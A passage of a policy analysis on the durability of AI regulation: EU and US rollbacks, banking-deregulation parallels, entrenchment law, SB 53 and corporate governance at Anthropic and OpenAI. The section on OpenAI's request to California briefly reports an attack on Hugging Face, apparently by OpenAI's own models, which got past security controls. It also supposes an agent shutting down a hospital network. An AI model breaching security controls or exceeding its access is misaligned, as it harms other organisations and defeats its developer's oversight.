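The first of these may matter less than it seems, because developers often change their systems and a significant change triggers the duties. The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in places. It banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it spelled out the powers of the EU's AI Office to inspect and fine the companies it supervises. But it weakened the high-risk regime by narrowing definitions and softening verbs, as well as by postponing it.

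The Omnibus left the core obligations on general-purpose models unchanged, according to the website Your AI Reference. The main rollback therefore affected rules on how businesses use AI much more than rules on how companies build the most capable models.

### Federal policy in the United States

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to tell the government about their safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Because Biden had created the requirement by executive order, Trump could end it without a vote in Congress.

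States were still passing AI laws, and Republicans in Congress tried to stop them through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1. That count overstates the opposition, because a compromise on a shorter moratorium had collapsed just before the vote and few senators wanted to be on record defending a measure that was about to fail. Even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it.

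The White House then tried to achieve by executive action what Congress had refused to pass. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, created the task force that challenges state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, was to issue a policy statement explaining when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. In March 2026, a policy framework warned states that inconsistent laws could be preempted.

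A president can't cancel a state law by order. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The privacy group EPIC has argued that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. But the order could have an effect without overriding them. Colorado suspended its act three days after the Justice Department's complaint and replaced it within three weeks, although the department never won a ruling. A legislature that already has doubts about its law may not want to spend years defending it.

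### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press figures cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Lau and colleagues put the new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

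National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the election result will make Congress far less likely to preempt state AI laws. Most Democratic proposals would set minimum federal rules and leave stricter state laws in place. The reworked FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on the most capable models, would reportedly override only weaker state laws.

Passing a strong federal law will be harder than blocking a moratorium. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats are four short. The president also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and overriding it takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. He also controls the Justice Department until January 2029, so the threat of lawsuits against states remains. The elections mainly protected state laws from a moratorium, one of the two ways the federal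 government had tried to displace them.

Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general's offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. The attorney general wins could matter for state laws that only an attorney general can enforce, such as Colorado's, although the new officials may not make AI a priority.

The election results of three state legislators show how hard it is to say whether voters reward people who regulate AI. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won seats in the House. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary in June after an industry-backed group spent $8 million opposing him and a group that favours regulation spent $15 million supporting him. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report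 in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Rutinel made his work on AI laws central to his campaign. He won six months after Colorado repealed the law he was best known for, so the repeal evidently didn't end his political career.

In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Both may be right, because a voter can care about AI and still choose a party for other reasons. Much of the concern was about data centres, which safety laws hardly cover.

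### The laws that have survived so far

California's SB 53 is the clearest example of an AI law that has held up. It has applied since January 2026, and legislators have not weakened it. This is partly because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator in 2024. SB 53 was a milder second attempt, so opponents of the first bill had less left to roll back.

New York's RAISE Act is a less clear case. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments in early 2026 kept the duties to publish and report, but removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January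 2027, so the ban was removed before it could apply.

Illinois' SB 315 is the newest of the three laws, so its survival is the weakest evidence of durability, since opponents have had the least time to attack it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Had the duties begun? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | Businesses in many sectors, and their AI suppliers | No | Postponed, suspended, then replaced |
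| EU high-risk duties | Businesses and public bodies in many sectors | No | Postponed and narrowed |
| EU duty to train staff in AI | Every provider and professional user of AI systems | Yes | Softened |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Developers of those models | Yes | Core duties unchanged |
| Biden's 2023 order | A few large developers | Yes | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of very large models | Yes | Unchanged |
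| New York's RAISE Act | A few large developers | No | Weakened before it took effect |

### Why some lasted and others did not

In these cases, laws with a broader scope also regulate more firms. Colorado's act covered employers, banks, landlords and insurers, most of which had never built an AI model. SB 53 covers only developers of very large models, and some of its duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A broad law gives more businesses a reason to object and creates more cases in which a duty written for one industry fits another badly. The AI Act is the best comparison, because the same lawmakers reopened the same law and postponed the broad duties while leaving the narrow ones almost untouched. But companies could already follow a code of practice for the narrow duties, while standards for the broad ones were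 not ready. Biden's order and the RAISE Act do not fit this explanation, since both lost strength despite binding few firms.

The burden of compliance explains some of the same cases. Colorado dropped the most demanding duties, such as impact assessments, and kept the notices. SB 53 added little work for the leading developers because most of them already published a safety framework. But Biden's order also required fairly little, mainly information about tests that developers were already running, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office.

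Legal risk clearly affected Colorado's timing, though the EU postponed its duties without any court forcing it to. If a court accepted the compelled speech claim made against Colorado's law, California's SB 53 could also be at risk, because it too requires companies to publish information. The claims about race and sex would not apply to SB 53, because it contains no duty to prevent discrimination.

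It also seems to matter whether companies are already complying. Colorado's act, the EU's high-risk duties and the strongest parts of the RAISE Act were all rolled back before they took effect, when companies still faced the full cost of complying and nobody had yet benefited. SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models, which were already in force, survived. The exceptions are Biden's order, which one person could revoke, and the EU's duty to train staff, which lawmakers softened 17 months after it began. This pattern could be misleading, though, because legislators tend to give businesses longer to prepare for burdensome duties, so a late start may be a sign that a duty was already unpopular.

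So few cases can't settle which explanation is right. Legislators clearly rolled back two of the five main laws (Colorado's and the EU's), while the other three, all state laws, survived in some form. If two of the five laws share a feature that has nothing to do with rollback, there is a one in ten chance that they are the two that failed, because there are ten possible pairs. Anyone who tests five independent features of this kind has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of finding at least one perfect match by luck. The proposed explanations are also hard to separate, because broad laws tend to be expensive, attract lawsuits and start late.

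The laws that have survived are also young. Colorado first postponed its act about 15 months after Polis signed it, and the Commission proposed its delay about 15 months after the AI Act entered into force. At the start of December 2026, SB 53 was 14 months old and the RAISE Act was not yet a year old. The RAISE Act and Colorado's replacement law are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. xAI can then renew its challenge to Colorado's law, because its agreement with the state lets it seek an injunction once the final rules are out.

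## Who pushes for weaker rules, and when they succeed

A common explanation for why safety rules weaken is that the companies they bind want weaker rules and few other people are paying attention. Scholars have developed this explanation in most detail for banking, where governments have tightened and loosened the rules several times. Much of it applies to AI, although AI companies and their critics have also done things it wouldn't predict.

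### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of five AI companies $20 million a year and is worth $1 a year to each of 300 million people. Its benefits total $300 million a year and its costs total $100 million. But any one of the companies would come out ahead by spending $10 million to get rid of the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an evening to defend a $1 benefit. Each person also has a reason to leave the defending to others, because they would keep the benefit if others did it.

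The political scientist James Q. Wilson called the politics of such rules "entrepreneurial" because they tend to pass only when a campaigner or legislator rouses the public. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) argues that these political entrepreneurs play the same role in finance. A crisis gives them reason to organise people, but once it has passed, the better organised groups regain their advantage. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* points out that people who would gain from a new financial rule may not know it, and most voters find the subject arcane.

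Safety rules are also hard to defend because nothing visible happens when they work. A company can show legislators what it spends on compliance, but nobody can point to the attack that a safeguard prevented. After several years without incidents, the rule starts to look unnecessary. But the lack of incidents doesn't settle whether to keep the rule, because it could mean either that the rule worked or that it was never needed.

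### Crisis and erosion in banking

Even if organised companies usually win, strict rules sometimes pass. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, explains this with a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". After a financial crisis, angry majorities overcome the industry's resistance and pass strict laws. Attention then moves elsewhere, and the industry lobbies quietly to undo them.

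Coffee traces the pattern back to 1720, when the British Parliament responded to a stock market bubble by banning companies that had no royal charter. The ban lasted until railway promoters needed to raise large sums. The US banking and securities laws that followed the crash of 1929 stayed largely intact for half a century, but Dodd-Frank, the main US law passed after the 2008 crisis, began to weaken within a few years. The theory therefore predicts the direction of change much better than its timing.

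Coffee thinks Dodd-Frank eroded quickly partly because the public had only a vague idea of whom to blame for the 2008 financial crisis. The law dealt with systemic risk, which is more abstract than fraud because it is the danger that one large bank's failure will bring down others. Banks could also argue that looser rules would mean more loans, and almost everyone likes easy credit. Even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks for this reason. Rules on catastrophic AI risk have some of the same weaknesses, since the danger is abstract and many people like AI products.

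Much of the erosion took place after Congress voted. Dodd-Frank told regulators to curb bonuses that encourage bankers to take dangerous risks. Draft rules would have made the largest banks hold back up to 60% of top executives' bonuses for up to four years. In the 2011 draft, a bank's own board could largely decide which other employees the rules covered. Regulators adopted neither that draft nor a 2016 revision, and the Trump administration then dropped the project, so the provision lost its force without a vote in Congress.

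Lobbyists have an advantage at this stage because the details are technical. According to *After Dodd-Frank*, the financial industry supplies many of the concepts and tools that regulators use, which gives it political power if nobody contests them. AI developers are in a similar position because they design many of the tests and write the safety frameworks that state laws rely on.

Congress loosened Dodd-Frank openly in 2018. The original law imposed its strictest oversight on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The new act raised that threshold in stages to $250 billion, which freed about two dozen banks from this oversight. The Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, but Coffee expected it to order stress tests for them only rarely. He pointed out that Countrywide, the largest US lender of risky mortgages before the 2008 crisis, would have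 fallen between the old and new thresholds.

Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023. Signature Bank and First Republic, which were also between the two thresholds, failed within two months. People disagree about how far the 2018 act was to blame. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision. Others reply that the stress tests of the time would probably have missed the problem, because their scenarios mostly had falling interest rates and Silicon Valley Bank lost money from rising ones. Supervisors had also found many of the bank's weaknesses but were slow to act. And the act let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks of this size, so some of the loosening was the regulator's choice.

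Coffee thought the EU was better protected than the United States because no single party controls it and lobbyists can't win by persuading one leader. The Digital Omnibus, which loosened the AI Act within two years, is evidence against this.

### When loosening is a repair

Some rules should be weaker. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, led to internal-control audits that were too expensive for small companies, and regulators and Congress soon relaxed the requirement. Coffee adds that almost everyone now thinks Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold was too low. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) defends AI regulation but cites estimates that Dodd-Frank raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Small banks bore a disproportionate share, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

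Yale law professor Romano, in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, traces Dodd-Frank's costly implementation to its political origins. Some critics go further and say that laws passed after a crash are always flawed and that legislators should avoid them. On this view, loosening the laws later partly repairs them. Coffee accepts that such laws often have flaws but says legislators usually remove these quickly. He worries that the loosening then continues until it reaches the useful parts.

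A rule can also come too early. Britain delayed a comprehensive AI bill, and Abiri considers it legitimate to worry that overly prescriptive rules might scare off investment. A government that waits can learn which duties are worth imposing, but may find them harder to pass into law if the companies have grown by then.

Relief from a rule can go further than the complaint that prompted it. Small banks had a strong case that Dodd-Frank cost them too much, and the 2018 act addressed that complaint fairly well by exempting banks with less than $10 billion in assets from a ban on trading for their own profit. But the act also loosened the rules for banks with $200 billion, which could afford compliance departments. When a rule is too expensive for small firms, legislators can exempt those firms and leave it in place for the rest.

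### What studies of repeal find

Coffee's examples may make the erosion of laws look more common than it is, because people write histories about laws that changed. Larger studies also cover laws that stayed the same.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed the domestic programmes that the US federal government set up between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress commonly ended or restructured these programmes and often changed their funding, although many scholars had believed them practically immortal. Congress was most likely to make these changes when its partisan balance differed substantially from that of the Congress that had created the programme.

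*Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) describes a database of major repeals over more than 130 years and finds that repeals spike when the majority party is united. Time out of power also matters. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) gives the example of 1995, when Republicans took control of both houses after a long period in the minority. In the statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in the party's unity raised the probability of repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it. Unity had no such effect for a party that had controlled both houses throughout the previous decade.

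The third study counts amendments as well as repeals. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) examined why Congress leaves some significant laws alone and changes others soon after passing them. A law's durability depended partly on the conditions under which it passed, particularly whether one party controlled the government and how far the House and Senate disagreed. Laws from diverse coalitions were less durable than laws from strong, united ones, which can protect their policy against later change. Court rulings and later political conditions also affected durability. Some of the amendments made laws stricter, so the results do not measure rollback alone.

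This seems to conflict with the view that a law lasts longer if both parties support it, but the three studies are compatible. A united party may be able to write a law that is hard to amend, but that law may be most at risk when its opponents return to power united and impatient. A drafter who relies on one party's support should therefore expect the greatest risk after a change of government. The revocation of President Biden's AI order fits this pattern. Colorado's act doesn't, because Democrats held the governorship and both houses of the legislature when the state passed it and when the state replaced it. The studies cover only Congress, and state legislatures may behave differently.

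### How yearly risk adds up

None of these studies gives a yearly risk for AI laws, but even a modest yearly risk adds up quickly. If the chance that someone weakens a rule is h every year, the chance that the rule lasts t years intact is (1 − h)^t.

| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 5 years | Chance of lasting 10 years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 13.5 years |
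| 10% | 59% | 35% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |

It is hard to tell which row a young law belongs in. Even a law with a 20% yearly risk of being rolled back would have a 77% chance of surviving for 14 months, as California's SB 53 has.

A rule is also less likely to last when several institutions can weaken it. Suppose a legislature, an agency and a court each independently have a 5% chance of weakening a rule in any year. The combined risk is about 14% a year, and the rule has a 46% chance of lasting five years intact. If the drafter closes off one of these routes, that chance rises to 60%.

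The risk is unlikely to be constant, though. Coffee's account implies that it is low just after a crisis and then rises. The AI laws described earlier mostly lost strength before their duties began, which suggests that the risk is high at the start. If the risk is 30% in each of the two years before a rule takes effect and 5% in each of the next three, the rule has a 42% chance of lasting all five years. A rule that took effect at once and faced a 5% risk every year would have a 77% chance. This comparison somewhat overstates the second rule's advantage, because companies might fight harder against a duty that gave them no time to prepare.

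### Lobbying, elections and threats to leave

In March 2025, AI companies answered the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan, and Abiri quotes several of the replies. OpenAI wrote that state rules could hurt the country's competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked officials to find and remove regulatory barriers to rapid AI deployment. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a moratorium on state AI laws, though the companies' letters may not have been the cause.

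By 2026, both sides of the AI regulation debate were spending heavily on elections, in what NDTV Profit called a $110 million midterm fight. Alex Bores lost his primary even though the group that favoured regulation outspent the industry-backed group by nearly two to one.

One primary is weak evidence about the effect of money, but the spending doesn't fit Olson's theory well. In his theory, the people who benefit from a rule are too scattered to fund a serious campaign, but here their side had the larger budget. The companies were also divided over SB 53, which Anthropic supported and OpenAI opposed. Supporters of AI rules may be weaker after the vote, when agencies work out the details and a campaign no longer has a candidate or an election date to organise around.

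Companies also warn that they will leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the rules, but OpenAI stayed. In 2025, responding to a British consultation on copyright, OpenAI wrote that investment and talent would go to places whose rules encourage AI development. Abiri also cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Saying this in a survey doesn't commit founders to moving, and they may want to move for reasons other than regulation, such as easier funding.

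A threat to leave a large market is hard to believe because the company would lose its customers there. Moving its headquarters wouldn't exempt it from a law that applies to everyone who sells there. Legislators have more reason to worry about a threat to move investment, because a company can build its next data centre elsewhere and keep selling as before.

### The race with China

US politicians and companies often argue that AI rules would let China take the lead. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the United States should out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". This argument helps AI companies, as easy credit helped the banks, by giving members of the public a reason to oppose safety rules that might benefit them.

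Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest between great powers. China's final rules on generative AI, issued in July 2023, dropped the draft's general licensing requirement. Abiri cites scholars who connect such leniency to competition with the West. Each government can therefore point to the other as a reason to ask less of its own companies.

Abiri says that the case for giving up safety rules to win the race depends on three assumptions.

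1. A country can turn a temporary gain in speed into a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Being first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of rapid development with few safeguards.

He disputes all three. Against the first, he reports that the best US model's lead over the best Chinese model on a popular chatbot ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. These figures are old for this field, and the ranking is based on which answers users prefer, so it may miss differences on harder tasks.

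Abiri disputes the second assumption by pointing to drug regulation, where the typical US review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after Congress modernised the process. But this compares slow regulation with faster regulation, not with no regulation. He also notes that China has binding rules, and that a security review delayed a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu by about six months. This undermines the idea that Chinese developers are unregulated, but it also shows that a safety review can cause a long delay.

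On the third assumption, Abiri argues that a country that races without safeguards creates dangerous capabilities that its rivals will have within months, so its lead is temporary but the dangers remain.

The best reply to Abiri is that if leads last only months, as his own evidence suggests, a short delay uses up a larger share of them. A two-month review takes a third of a six-month lead but a twelfth of a two-year lead. A brief lead could also be decisive if it came when AI was speeding up AI research, because the leader could then pull further ahead. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. This possibility has looked less remote since November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

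The reply is a serious objection to rules that hold models back for months. It hardly applies to a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident, which takes staff time but need not delay a release. The reply also supports some safety rules. A country that takes the race seriously should want its developers to protect their model weights, because a rival that can steal a model also benefits from the leader's extra speed. A drafter who expects the race argument can state how many weeks each duty would add to a release, and separate the duties that add none.

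### OpenAI's request to California

Coffee's account predicts that demand for strict rules will rise after a disaster and that the industry will resist them. OpenAI's request that California strengthen SB 53 fits the predicted demand but not the predicted resistance. The company published the request on 21 August 2026, about a month after the attack on Hugging Face came to light. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53.

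The law's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the attack, which OpenAI revealed voluntarily. The company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security controls.

OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could both get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it might not cover an AI agent that shut down a hospital's network without reading any files. If legislators adopted this wording, they would be preparing for a repeat of the last accident, a common weakness of laws written after a crisis.

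OpenAI may have been alarmed by what its models did. It may also have wanted competitors to bear costs it had already accepted in adding monitoring to its own work, or hoped that a modest amendment would prevent a stricter one. Any of these motives could have led to much the same request. OpenAI's motives would become clearer if legislators proposed a broader definition of an incident and the company had to support or oppose it.

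SB 53 was still unchanged at the start of December. This is only weak evidence that the law can resist being rolled back, because California's legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI made its request. Legislators can take up the request in 2027, when the attack will be several months old and fewer voters may remember it.

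## Choosing where to place a rule

Where a rule is placed determines how many people must agree to remove it and whether outsiders hear about the removal beforehand. For example, when OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training, it could have added the same duty to its own safety framework that day. OpenAI can edit that framework alone, whereas changing a California statute takes both houses of the legislature and usually the governor.

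### Instruments from easiest to hardest to undo

The table ranks eight places where a drafter in the United States could put a rule. The order is rough.

| Instrument | Who can change it, and how | Typical speed | Who must hear of it | Who can sue over the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Management, often with the board's approval | Days | Nobody, unless a law such as SB 53 requires publication | Hardly anyone |
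| Executive order | The president or governor, by signing another order | A day | The public, after the signing | People it harms, who rarely win |
| Board or trust approval | A majority of directors or trustees | Days or weeks | Usually nobody outside the company | Stockholders, in limited cases |
| Corporate charter | The board, then a stockholder vote | Weeks or months | Stockholders and the state of incorporation | Stockholders |
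| Settlement with a public authority | Both sides by agreement, or a court | Weeks or months | The authority, and any court that approved it | The authority, but rarely outsiders |
| Agency regulation | The agency, after publishing a proposal and considering comments | Often a year or more | The public, in advance | People and firms that the change harms |
| Statute | A majority of each house, plus the president or governor | Weeks to many years | The public, through the legislative record | Mostly people with a constitutional argument |
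| Constitutional provision | For the US Constitution, two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states | Years | The public | Almost nobody |

Many of the rules for the most capable models are still in the first row. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from oversight of sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments. He considers the voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six, but also the one that operates in practice for the most capable systems.

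An executive order has more authority than a company policy but is about as easy to undo, as the reversal of Biden's order showed. Trump's June 2026 order on government access to models before release leaves less to undo because it set up only a voluntary framework, according to CSIS, which notes that the White House had briefly explored a government review before release.

A regulation can be harder to remove than a statute, because an agency must give reasons for a repeal and a legislature need not. In 1983 the US Supreme Court blocked the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. Colorado's legislators did not have to meet that test when they replaced the state's AI Act in 2026, and the new bill went from introduction to signature in 13 days. California also has an option between an ordinary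 statute and a constitutional provision. If voters pass a law by ballot initiative, legislators can't amend it without another public vote unless the initiative allows them to.

### Why a legislature can't simply forbid repeal

Legislators who want a law to last might add a clause that allows repeal only by a two-thirds vote. In the United States such a clause would generally fail, because each legislature has the same powers as the one before it, so a later majority could repeal the clause and the law together. The Supreme Court accepted the principle that successive legislatures have equal powers in 1810, in *Fletcher v. Peck*.

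The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged the principle in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). They argued that nothing in the US Constitution forbids a legislature from entrenching a statute, which means making it harder to change than an ordinary statute. They noted that legislatures already bind their successors in other ways, such as by borrowing money that later taxpayers must repay. They also thought entrenchment could be useful, because people can believe a government's promise if the government can make it hard to break. This would help in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example.

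Entrenchment could let a majority that is about to lose an election lock in its policies with one last vote. As a compromise, John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport proposed in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003) that a law may require a large majority for repeal only if it passed by the same large majority. That deals with most of the unfairness, but a two-thirds majority can also be wrong, and this is a considerable risk for AI. If legislators had entrenched a computing threshold in 2024, a minority could now keep it in place even after it stopped identifying the dangerous models.

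Courts have not adopted Posner and Vermeule's view, so a drafter can't rely on it. But a legislature can use contracts to make repeal expensive. In the 1980s federal regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress changed the rules in 1989, and the Supreme Court decided in 1996 that Congress was free to do so but the government owed the banks damages. Contracts work less well for safety rules, because the people whom the rule protects have usually not signed one.

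In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs describe practical ways to entrench a policy. A policy can strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents. It can change who belongs to the political community, for example through immigration or voting rights, though this has little bearing on an AI rule. It can also change how decisions are made, for example by moving them to an independent agency, which opponents would then have to win over as well. Levinson and Sachs ask why courts condemn a formal ban on repeal but tolerate practical barriers that may constrain a later majority just as much. They mean this partly as a criticism, but drafters can also infer from it that the practical methods are mostly legal.

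### How SB 53 makes a company's framework binding

SB 53 is an attempt to give a company policy some of the force of a statute. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, sets out these steps for a large developer:

1. The developer writes a framework on ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using its own models internally.
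2. It publishes the framework and must "implement" and "comply with" it.
3. It reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
4. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt.

Since January 2026, California law has required companies to follow their frameworks, which were previously only promises. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty for violations, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains.

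The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A company would lose far more by delaying a valuable model for a long time than by paying one fine. The fine alone can't make the commitment credible, though a public finding that the company broke the law might cost it much more.

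The larger weakness is that the developer still writes the content. It must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard. A developer could write that it hires outside evaluators whenever it thinks they would be useful, and then comply without ever hiring any.

A company can also weaken a framework that started out strong. It must justify the change, but nobody has to accept the justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification", so the company also makes the first judgment about which changes need explaining. Because it has 30 days to publish its justification, a company could arguably drop a test, release the model that the test would have delayed, and explain the change afterwards. It would have to disclose at release how much outside evaluators had been involved, so a careful reader might notice the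 change before the company explained it.

SB 53 is therefore much better at preventing secret breaches than open weakening. It still improves on the unexplained changes that Stelling and colleagues found in 2025, because a developer in California now has to give a reason, which critics can dispute.

### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act leaves most of the same gap. Developers write their own frameworks, and a duty to use outside evaluators was removed from the bill before the governor signed it. New York does require faster reporting of serious incidents, within 72 hours rather than the 15 days California generally allows. It has also created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations. If that office set minimum contents for frameworks, it could close part of the gap without another vote in the legislature.

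The EU's Code of Practice also lets developers write their own frameworks and propose their own thresholds. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and companies can't change that duty. If a company that has signed the Code changes its framework, it must send the new version to the EU's AI Office and explain why. If the Office decides that the company no longer meets the Act's requirements, it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, so it doesn't have to follow the Code's procedures, but it still has to assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act.

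The EU arrangement has its own weakness, which is that less information is made public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that some information California makes developers publish goes only to regulators in the EU. Under California's law, outsiders can see a developer weaken its framework but can't stop it. The EU's AI Office can object, but if it is slow or timid, outsiders may not know there was anything to object to.

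### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Some companies have tried to protect safety through their corporate structure rather than a particular rule. Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the main innovation was adding a trust to this form.

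The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect their own successors. It holds a special share that lets it elect and remove most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and in practice it fills four of the seven seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to act through those directors.

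The Trust's majority also depends on whether it fills its four board seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the four was still vacant in early October, after a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The procedure for changing the Trust is complicated and has been partly secret. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), ailabwatch reported that from November 2025 the company's charter would require either 85% of stockholders' votes or large majorities within several groups of them to change the Trust's provisions. A change would also need 75% of the board, so two directors could block it. By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the charter that let stockholders override the Trust. But *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*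 quotes the company's lawyers as writing that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it. That power is presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. The lawyers also wrote that the company and some long-standing stockholders could enforce the agreement, but did not mention people whom a dangerous model might harm.

Anthropic then added a second centre of power before it listed its shares in November 2026. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares drafts of the company's filing and finds that the first had no special share for the founders. The final structure gives the seven founders a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and they decide by majority how to vote it. The share lapses only after the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days and a further 450-day transition has passed, according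 to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote on special matters through shares of their own, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. They are an unusual group to give a veto, and perhaps a fairly good one, since they don't personally profit from the pledged stock, though they still work for the company and its founders.

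Outside investors therefore can't force Anthropic to weaken a safety rule, which protects the rule from one common source of pressure. The founders and the Trust's directors can still weaken it. The Trust already existed in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its powers determine who makes the decisions, but those people can still decide that a safeguard isn't worth keeping.

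### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI's arrangement can be enforced from outside the company by state attorneys general, who supervise charities, because a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has always controlled the business. When OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, and it made several commitments to them in return.

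- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
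- The company must give notice of significant changes to its governance.

The committee can stop a particular model directly, which Anthropic's Trust cannot do. Whether it would do so depends on its members, who are chosen by the Foundation's board. When the arrangement began, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the people supervising a release often wanted it themselves.

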